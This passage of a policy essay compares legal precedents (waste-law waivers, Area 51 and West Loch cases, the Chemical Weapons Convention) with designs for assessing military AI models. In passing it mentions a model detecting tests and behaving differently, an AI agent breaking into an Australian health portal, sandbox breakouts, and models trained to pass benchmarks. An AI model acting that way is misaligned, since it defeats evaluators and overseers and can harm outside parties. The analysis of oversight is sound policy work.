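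Nuclear and aviation oversight also improved after events that governments could not hide. Chernobyl drew attention to American reactors, and the deaths of 14 people forced an inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft. A model that misranks intelligence reports on a classified network may leave no such visible evidence, so an overseer who investigates only after an accident might never investigate.

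## Military exemptions in environmental law and the Chemical Weapons Convention

American environmental law and the Chemical Weapons Convention apply to armed forces by default, unlike most nuclear and aviation safety rules. Both accommodate secrecy and military need through provisions narrower than a blanket exclusion.

### Waste rules with a presidential waiver

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 governs hazardous waste in the United States. Govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires every federal department to follow the same federal, state and local waste rules as a private company. For example, an air base needs a permit to store used solvents if a paint factory would need one.

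For years it was unclear whether regulators could punish a base that broke these rules. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress waived it that October in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, so states can now fine a military base. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must also enforce the law against a federal department as it would against anyone else, though the department may confer with the head of the EPA before an order becomes final. Officials do not personally pay civil fines for their official acts, but they can go to prison for crimes. The states and the EPA therefore have much stronger powers than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only advise.

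Congress made some allowances for defence. For three years, agencies could not be fined for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, and the Energy Department got longer if it followed an approved clean-up plan. The EPA's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* also has separate headings for munitions and government ships. Munitions needed their own rule because someone has to decide when an old shell becomes waste.

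The President can exempt a site if the exemption is "in the paramount interest of the United States". An exemption lasts at most a year, and renewing it requires a new decision. Lack of money is not a valid reason unless the President asked Congress for the money and Congress refused. The Act also required the President to report every exemption to Congress each January, with reasons, but a later law ended that requirement in May 2000.

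### Area 51

In 1994 former workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, known as Area 51, filed two lawsuits. They claimed that the open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them, according to RCFP's *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998). One suit accused the Air Force of breaking the waste rules, and the other accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

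The suit against the EPA achieved a good deal, as Judge Rymer (1998) recounts in *Kasza v. Browner*. After the workers sued, EPA staff with security clearances inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995. The Air Force gave the agency an inventory of its waste and signed an agreement with it on future compliance. Nevada officials with security clearances, who had had access to the base since 1990, received the inspection report.

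The trial judge then found that the waste law had no exception for classified information, so the EPA had to publish the reports unless the President granted a waiver. President Clinton granted one in September 1995, in *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (Federal Register, 1995). It released the base only from disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, and every other waste rule still applied. President George W. Bush was still renewing the waiver in September 2003 (*Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada*, Federal Register, 2003). President Carter had granted a much broader exemption in 1980, which freed Fort Allen, a military base in Puerto Rico, from the whole waste law and from other environmental laws.

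The workers lost their suit against the Air Force. Its secretary, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets the head of a department keep military secrets out of court. She argued that an enemy could learn what the base did from the chemicals in its air, soil or waste, and could rule out some activities from missing ones. The appeals court agreed that any trial would expose secrets. In November 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

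One of the appeal judges, Wallace Tashima, accepted the outcome but objected to part of the reasoning. Congress had let only the President grant waivers, which lasted a year at a time and had to be reported to Congress. He thought those conditions would achieve little if any department head could obtain the same secrecy through the privilege, with no time limit and no report. The majority replied that a waiver frees a base from a duty, while the privilege only keeps evidence out of a trial. The distinction is real, but the workers still could not use the evidence they needed to prove their case.

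The litigation is good evidence that cleared civilians can inspect a secret base without publishing what they find. However, the EPA inspected only after the workers sued, and the people who said the waste had harmed them could not use the results. The same team of Justice Department lawyers also defended the EPA and the Air Force, which the EPA was supposed to police. The court allowed this, but it suggests how hard it is for an inspector to be fully independent of its own government's military.

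### A broader waiver in 2026

Presidents can grant broader waivers than Clinton's. Trump (2026), in *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations*, used a similar power in the Clean Water Act to exempt jet training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada for one year starting 20 April. An environmental group was already challenging the training in court. The waiver removes nearly all federal, state and local water pollution requirements. It leaves in place the federal standards for new sources of pollution and for toxic pollutants, which the Act does not let a president waive.

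The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that "excessive regulation threatens operational effectiveness", but it does not identify any water rule that had grounded a pilot. The determination adds that the Air Force may not have needed permits in the first place. A court might well refuse to question such a decision, since Tashima doubted that judges could review a president's view of the country's paramount interest.

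The limits on waivers are therefore mostly procedural, but they are still useful because anyone can read this waiver and learn what it covers and when it ends. The EU AI Act's military exclusion never expires, and an army can rely on it without announcing it.

### Assessment that the public cannot read

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In the late 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered weapons stores at West Loch in Hawaii. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but whether they did was secret. The Navy made a shorter assessment and found no significant impact, so it wrote no statement. Local groups sued, arguing that the Navy had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident so close to three air facilities.

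An appeals court ordered the Navy to write a "hypothetical" environmental impact statement on storing nuclear weapons at West Loch, without admitting that any were there. The Supreme Court overturned the order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice Rehnquist explained that the National Environmental Policy Act is meant to make agencies consider the environment before they decide and to inform the public, and that secrecy limits only the second aim. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons there, it would still have to consider the consequences, and the Pentagon's own regulations could fairly be read as requiring a full statement for internal use.

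The rest of the ruling makes this duty hard to enforce. The Court held that the Navy did not have to prepare a statement merely because the stores were "nuclear capable", since only a proposal to store nuclear weapons there would require one. The Navy still had to comply with the law, but whether it had made such a proposal was secret, so the Court declared its compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny".

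Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but wanted the Court to state the duty more firmly. He pointed out that the Act has no exception for classified proposals. The Pentagon's regulations at the time also required officials to put secret material in annexes where feasible, so that the public could read the rest.

An AI law could have the same problem as the one shown by the ruling on "nuclear capable" stores. Suppose an army holds Heron, a model that can break into computer networks. If the law requires an assessment only when a use is proposed, the army has no duty to assess Heron until it proposes to break into a network, and that proposal would probably be secret. The law can avoid this problem by requiring an assessment whenever a model has the capability, even if no one has proposed using it.

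### Deference to military judgment

Secrecy mattered much less in a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2008. The Navy was training crews off southern California to use sonar to detect submarines, and conservation groups argued that the sound injured whales and dolphins. The groups wanted a full environmental impact statement, but the Navy had written a 293-page assessment that found no significant impact.

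The Navy already had a two-year waiver from the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Act lets the Secretary of Defense grant exemptions, so the Defense Department was deciding on a request from one of its own services. It did attach conditions, including that each ship have at least five lookouts with binoculars and switch off its sonar if an animal came within 200 yards.

A trial judge added six restrictions on the Navy's sonar use, and the Navy challenged two. One extended the distance at which ships had to shut off sonar to 2,200 yards, which made the shutdown area around each ship more than 100 times larger. The other required ships to reduce sonar power when water temperatures let sound travel farther. The President then exempted the Navy from a coastal protection law, and a White House council approved a substitute for the usual environmental review, but the lower courts kept the restrictions.

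In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the two challenged restrictions on the Navy's sonar training. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts owe "great deference" to officers' professional judgment about the importance of a military interest, although such interests "do not always trump other considerations". The Court did not decide whether the Navy had to prepare an environmental impact statement, but noted that a judge could order one without stopping the exercises.

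An army that wanted to skip a model assessment could cite this deference, but *Winter* would support it only weakly. The Court deferred to naval officers because they know what sailors need to practise, and officers have no similar expertise in whether a model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The Court also stressed that sonar training had gone on for 40 years and was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects". A newly trained model is much closer to that description. *Winter* gives better support to an army that wants to keep using a model while someone assesses it.

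### A ban by purpose that binds armies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by their intended use. Under Article II, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, calls this rule the general purpose criterion.

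The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for purposes including industry, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military activities that do not use poison as a method of warfare. An army may fuel rockets with hydrazine, which is toxic, because this use does not depend on its toxicity. It may also keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it may not load it into shells.

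The treaty therefore regulates by purpose without exempting armies, whose conduct is its main concern. People who discuss AI law often treat "purpose-based" and "exempts defence" as the same idea, but a drafter can choose each separately:

| What the rule depends on | Exempts defence | Binds armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or use | EU AI Act rules on AI systems | Chemical Weapons Convention |
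| What the thing is or can do | South Korea's safety duties for large models | US hazardous-waste law, subject to waivers |

Since anyone can claim a good purpose, the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to the OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), states consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if it has been developed or used as a weapon, or has a high potential for such use. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.

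The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules help determine what countries must declare and where inspectors go, but they do not limit the ban on chemical weapons. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use it widely, yet chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not listed at the time. States added Novichok agents later, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Defenders of compute thresholds for AI want the thresholds to work the same way as the schedules.

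### Inspecting military sites

Inspectors regularly visit military and industrial sites that countries have declared, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). A country that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Under the rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspection team must be as small as the task allows, and nobody from either country may serve on it.

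Managed access protects military secrets during inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by letting the host negotiate with the inspectors over what they may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of entering all of them, or limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

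Routine inspections have a long record, but by 2021 no country had ever requested a challenge inspection. Managed access is therefore largely untested where it would matter most, when an army denies having a secret programme and a rival does not believe it. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, finds that the OPCW has successfully handled a range of cases where countries fell short of their duties, sometimes through informal clarification or technical help. These milder methods suit a country that wants to comply. But Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out sarin and chlorine attacks in 2017 and 2018.

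### Military emissions

Climate agreements rely much more on what governments choose to disclose about their armed forces. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, countries could omit from their national totals any emissions from multilateral military operations and from fuel for international flights and shipping. The United States had pressed for these exclusions. The 2015 Paris Agreement has no military exemption, but it does not require countries to report military emissions separately. Some countries publish partial figures, some combine military fuel with other categories, and many publish nothing useful.

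In 2022 two British groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated that armed forces and their suppliers produce about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They extrapolated from the few armed forces that publish reasonable data, so the true share could be well above or below that. When a country reports no figure, outsiders cannot tell whether its armed forces emit little, keep poor records or are withholding the figure.

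Armies have some reason to be cautious about publishing detailed fuel records, which could reveal where units are and how ready they are to fight. An annual national total would reveal far less. Governments that promised to report voluntarily on dangerous AI capabilities could leave similar gaps. The missing information would be harder to estimate than military fuel use, because fuel purchases leave traces in trade and budget records.

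### Weights instead of chemicals

The presidential waiver could be adapted for models. A law could require every army to assess the models it buys, and let a named minister waive the duty for a named model, in writing and for a fixed time. A waiver that ended whenever the model changed significantly would suit models better than one that always lasted a year. The waiver would also need to cover every copy of the model.

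Assessment without publication transfers best to AI, and some oversight proposals already use it. An army could disclose that it had tested Heron but keep the results, tools and data in a secret annex. The annex should go to cleared civilians, as the inspection report at Groom Lake did, because at West Loch nobody outside the government could tell whether the Navy had met its duty to assess.

The general purpose criterion carries over less well, because it relies partly on quantities. A country with 50 tonnes of nerve agent cannot plausibly claim that it needs it all to test gas masks. The number of copies of Heron is weak evidence of an army's intentions, because one copy can serve several purposes. An inspector could look for other inconsistencies. For example, if an army said it used Heron only for payroll but had trained it further on exploit code, the training data would be good evidence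 that the stated purpose was false. But the army could hide that version and show the inspector the original.

The deletion of a model is also much harder to verify than the destruction of chemicals. The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons stockpile in July 2023, and inspectors could watch it happen. Inspectors who watched an army delete a model could not confirm that no other copy existed.

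A secret model could be tested through a form of managed access. Just as chemical analysis can report only whether listed substances are present, a test could report only whether the model exceeds a set level of dangerous ability, without revealing the army's prompts or data. The result would be less reliable than a chemical analysis, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The laboratories that analyse samples for the OPCW must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep their status, and AI evaluators could face a similar requirement, such as finding an ability deliberately trained into a model.

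The treaty also depends on broad agreement that armies should not have chemical weapons. It already forbids an army from using Heron to develop one, even if a national AI law exempts military use. There is no such agreement about offensive hacking, and many governments want their armed forces to be capable of it. A law on models therefore could not simply copy the treaty's ban on every purpose it does not permit.

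## Designs that combine model duties with defence oversight

A legislature has options between civilian control of an army's AI and no outside assessment. Nuclear, aviation and environmental precedents suggest several, and proposals from 2026 add others. The five designs below differ in who tests a model such as Heron, who may read the results and whether anyone can hold the model back.

### Developer duties with separate oversight of use

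In the simplest design, the developer must test the model's capabilities and a defence body oversees its use. Any developer whose model exceeded a threshold would test it, reduce the dangers it found and secure the weights before giving the model to any customer. A civilian regulator would read the results and could order more tests, fine the developer or delay the first delivery. A defence overseer would then check that each military use was lawful and that the system was reliable enough for it. The overseer could do this without expertise in nerve agents, and the regulator would not need to know how the army used Heron.

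Different people have proposed the two parts. In the US House, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal safeguards for developers. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a revised outline of 19 November would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal safeguards. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the bill would license "independent verification organizations", outside experts who judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

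The commentary describes the resulting market for verification as a benefit, but verifiers would have a commercial reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them. A legal duty would still improve on voluntary testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that early testing agreements between NIST and two developers did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company.

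### Australia's plan for a regulator

Australia's government has committed to legislating the duties that fall on developers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

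On 10 November Australian ministers announced mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for companies: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated rules. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the assessments.

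The plan does not appear to address defence, as Piper Alderman mentions neither a military exemption nor duties for the armed forces. The protections would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. On its face, that includes a company whose only Australian customer is the army. Defence Minister Richard Marles supported independent assessment of AI models when the government announced the plan. But the government calls AI a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so it could still add an exemption.

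ASPI's *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026) reports that draft laws are expected early in 2027. The government has not said whether the threshold will depend on compute, capability, revenue or something else. A revenue test could miss a start-up that sold one powerful model to one army.

An Australian parliamentary committee has since proposed embedding evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Developers that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. An evaluator inside Heron's developer could see how the company altered the model for an army instead of relying on its written account. If the customer were the Pentagon, however, the evaluator would need American clearance to see the classified parts.

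### The American defence bill

Congress could oversee military use through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers to use the fiscal 2027 bill to ensure that the defence department develops military AI safely, ethically and in line with its legal obligations.

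The House's two main AI provisions are more modest, and neither requires a capability evaluation, as MeriTalk describes them. *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation. The committee's version also had a framework for faster security approval, deployment and governance of models on the department's AI platforms, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

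The Senate failed to begin debate on its bill on 14 July, but the House passed its own version on 22 July. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain because of disputes over spending and Iran. Its prospects then improved. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures on chip exports and expected to release the final text within days. They had not released it by 4 December, so it was unclear whether the AI provisions had survived.

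The army's staff could use the incident programme to report a failure of Heron's controls on a classified network, but the bank might never hear about it. A combined design should let a cleared official describe the flaw to the developer without describing the network.

Developer duties work well when an army uses a commercial model unchanged. They can also cover a version the developer alters, or a model a company builds only for the army, if the law has no military exclusion for models and the duties begin before the developer first hands over the model. They do not cover changes the army itself makes to Heron or an open-weight model, and the defence overseer examines only how the army uses the model.

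### One safety report with a classified annex

Under this design, the developer writes one safety report for all versions of a model. The public part describes the tests and main findings. A classified annex explains what changed in the defence version, which tools it uses and how it performed. Cleared evaluators read both parts before the army uses the model in operations. They can demand more tests, and must say publicly whether the annex supports the public findings. They would need a separate legal power to stop the model's use.

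The idea for the annex comes by analogy from the Pentagon's old environmental rules, but the Federation of American Scientists has proposed outside assessors who could read it. Under its proposal, which concerns the voluntary cyber reviews under Executive Order 14409, the Department of Defense would designate federally funded research and development centres as the assessors. These centres are independent organisations that do long-term research for a government agency. The candidates include the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

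The centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get models early.

The Federation concedes that outside assessors would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is convincing about the facilities, but it is less clear that the staff could test frontier models, since experience with AI and cybersecurity projects does not guarantee that skill.

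A bigger problem is that the centres would be independent of developers but not of the Pentagon, which would designate them and already pays for much of their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes a research centre of this kind sponsored by the Commerce Department. Its evaluators would depend less on the Pentagon. But the laboratory would also support export promotion, so the department would have its own interest in American models passing.

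Evaluators should also be able to share their findings with the developer after removing the army's data and plans, because Heron's engineers cannot fix a flaw that evaluators are not allowed to describe to them. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that under the order's classified benchmark, developers without security clearance might not learn how their own models scored.

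The annex adds the most for an altered commercial model and little for an unchanged one. For an open-weight model, the army would have to write the annex, because the original developer may not know it has a military customer. For a military-only model, nearly the whole report would be secret.

### An exemption that depends on an equivalent standard

A legislature could exempt defence from the civilian AI law for as long as the defence ministry's own rules required comparable assessment. This is analogous to aviation, where states may exempt their military aircraft but must have "due regard" for civil ones. A parliamentary committee, advised by security-cleared evaluators, would compare the two sets of rules and read a sample of test records before the exemption began and whenever either set of rules changed. If the defence standard fell short, the civilian duties would apply.

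Two standards are equivalent only if they would detect the same dangers and their assessors are similarly independent. The published text of the US memorandum NSPM-11 would not be equivalent to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, because it requires reliability but no capability evaluation. It would still pass a comparison with US federal law, which imposes no such duty on civilian developers. Under this design, military duties cannot be stricter than the existing civilian ones, so it could work in the EU or South Korea but would do almost nothing in the US or the UK until those governments impose civilian duties.

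EU member states would probably object to the European Commission judging their defence rules, because the treaties reserve national security to them. National parliaments could judge the rules instead, though they might reach 27 different conclusions.

The penalty also lacks credibility, since few legislators would impose civilian duties on an army at war because its testing rules had fallen below standard. A more realistic approach would be to give the ministry six months to correct the rules and to inform the legislature in the meantime.

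Because this condition binds the armed force, it can cover models the force builds, downloads or alters itself. It adds little for a commercial model used unchanged, because the developer already has to test it.

### A waiver that expires

An army would have to assess every general model it acquired, unless a named minister waived the duty for a particular model, in writing and for a limited time. The minister would grant the waiver before the army used the model, based on the army's explanation of why it could not wait for the assessment. The legislature would receive the reasons for the waiver, in secret if necessary. The waiver is analogous to one in American hazardous-waste law.

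Kasanmascheff explains that the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, would as introduced require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The same procedure for AI waivers would give Congress information but little control, because a president can veto a joint resolution. A 30-day wait would also defeat the purpose of an emergency waiver. A better design would let the waiver begin at once and expire after 60 days unless the legislature voted to extend it.

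Officials may also fail to send the reports. Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. A similar penalty for late waiver reports, though petty, might work.

A waiver does not produce an assessment, and a legislature could keep extending it. Its main benefit is that legislators would know which models had no assessment. That works in principle on all four routes, but a unit that downloaded an open-weight model for a small project might not realise that it needed a waiver.

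### An independent authority for defence AI

An independent defence AI safety authority would follow the example of Britain's Military Aviation Authority. It would have cleared staff, a protected budget and a head whom the defence ministry could not dismiss for an unwelcome finding. The army would register every general-purpose model it held. Before a model entered operational use, the authority would examine it, the changes made to it and the test records, and could run its own tests.

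The oversight body would judge whether a model endangered people and whether the army had tested it properly, but not whether a mission was wise. It could keep a model out of service or order repairs. A minister could overrule it only in writing, with a copy to the legislature.

Richards and Arrington (2026) make a more general case for independent oversight of frontier AI in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, an essay for Just Security. They start from the premise that advanced AI is no longer just commercial software and that governments now view it as a strategic national asset. This premise could equally support tighter military control, because governments usually want to control strategic assets themselves. The "sandbox breakouts" in the essay's subtitle are a better reason for independence, because a model that escapes its test environment can harm people outside the army,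 whose interests a defence ministry may neglect.

Staffing would be difficult. The Military Aviation Authority struggled to fill its posts, and people who can test frontier models are scarce and can earn far more at AI companies. Information Age reported that the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the capable people for Australia's plan were. A small country might do better to give security clearances to staff at its existing AI safety institute.

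The authority could cover all four routes because its powers would apply to any general model the army held, but it would still depend on the army to register its models honestly.

### Reassessing what changed

Each design needs a rule for defence versions, because armies and developers keep changing models after the first assessment. By analogy with the supplemental certificates for military versions of civil aircraft, the rule could work as follows:

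1. Whoever changes the weights, filters, instructions or tools records the change and tells the assessor.
2. The assessor decides which earlier findings the change could have made unreliable.
3. Testers run the relevant tests on the old and new versions under the same conditions, and add tests for abilities the change may have created.
4. The army waits for the assessor to accept the results before using the new version in operations, unless a minister grants a short waiver.

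Suppose the army trains Heron on exploit code and turns off a filter. Testers would repeat the cyber tests and check what a disloyal analyst could now get from the model. If the servers had not changed, testers would not need to inspect them again. The assessor could approve routine edits to instructions in advance to keep the paperwork manageable.

The duty should apply to the military as well as to developers, however small the change to the model. The EU's test, which counts only modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute, would exclude nearly all military fine-tuning.

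The rule still depends on people reporting their changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* supports making regular benchmarking a permanent part of defence testing. Repeating some tests on a schedule could reveal unreported changes. Testers should replace some of the tests each time so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.

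### Delay, leaks, capture and suppliers

A waiver delays the army least, because the army can use the model without waiting for an assessment. Developer duties also cause little delay, because most testing happens before the sale. The annex and the authority add work after someone has altered the model, when the Pentagon may already be trying to meet its 30-day deployment target. Assessors could save time by testing capability alongside the usual cybersecurity checks, and the House's framework for faster deployment could provide for this.

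The annex and the authority also carry the greatest risk of leaks, because each would collect records of what military models can do and how to get around their safeguards. Evaluators could reduce this risk by working where the model already runs and leaving the records there, as embedded evaluators would. However, each additional person with deep access could also leak information.

An assessor that depends on the defence ministry for money, access or future work is at risk of capture. This includes research centres with defence contracts and authorities whose staff expect to return to the armed forces. Civilian funding helps reduce this risk. The legislature could also publish how often ministers overruled their assessors without revealing anything about the models.

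Developer duties give a company little reason to refuse military customers in particular, because the same duties apply when it sells to a bank. A company might still leave a small country altogether. Australia's parliamentary committee recorded evidence that suppliers' decisions and foreign export controls can restrict access to models, even for close allies, according to Piper Alderman. The committee recommended more support for adapting open-weight models. This would reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers, but an army that adapted open-weight models would be using the kind of model that developer duties cover worst.

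Extra duties for defence sales could discourage small firms, which may not be able to afford secure testing. The government could pay for those tests or accept results from an ally, provided the ally could share them.

| | Developer duties and separate oversight of use | Report with a classified annex | Exemption tied to an equivalent standard | Time-limited waiver | Defence AI safety authority |
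|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Combines proposals for civilian and defence law | Annex by analogy; assessors from the Federation of American Scientists | Analogy with aviation | Analogy with waste law | Analogy with military aviation |
| Who acts | Developer, regulator and defence overseer | Developer or army; cleared evaluators | Defence ministry and parliamentary committee | Minister and legislature | Army and authority |
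| When | Before the first handover, then before each new use | Before operational use | Before the exemption begins, and when rules change | Before use; again at expiry | Before operational use |
| Information | Developer's tests; the overseer also sees the use | Public report and secret annex | Both sets of rules and sample records | Army's reasons for skipping the assessment | The model, its changes and all test records |
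| Power | Fines or delay for developers; limits on use | Demand more tests; contradict the public report | Restore civilian duties | Let the waiver expire | Keep a model out of service, subject to a written override |
| Commercial model, unchanged | Strong | Adds little | Adds little | Shows a missing assessment | Strong |
| Commercial model, altered | Strong if the developer alters it | Strong | Good if the defence standard covers changes | Shows a missing assessment | Strong |
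| Open-weight model | Misses the army's version | Army must write the annex | Good if the standard covers downloads | Fails if nobody asks for a waiver | Good if registered |
| Military-only model | Good if a company supplies it and no exclusion applies | Works mostly in secret | Good | Shows a missing assessment | Strong if registered |
| Delay | Low for the army | Moderate | Low once approved | Very low | Highest at first |
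| Leaks | Low | High | Moderate | Low | High |
| Capture by defence | Low for model tests, higher for use | Depends on who funds the evaluators | High if the ministry judges itself | High if extensions become routine | Moderate, with a protected budget |
| Loss of suppliers | Low for large markets | Moderate for small firms | Low | Low | Moderate for small firms |
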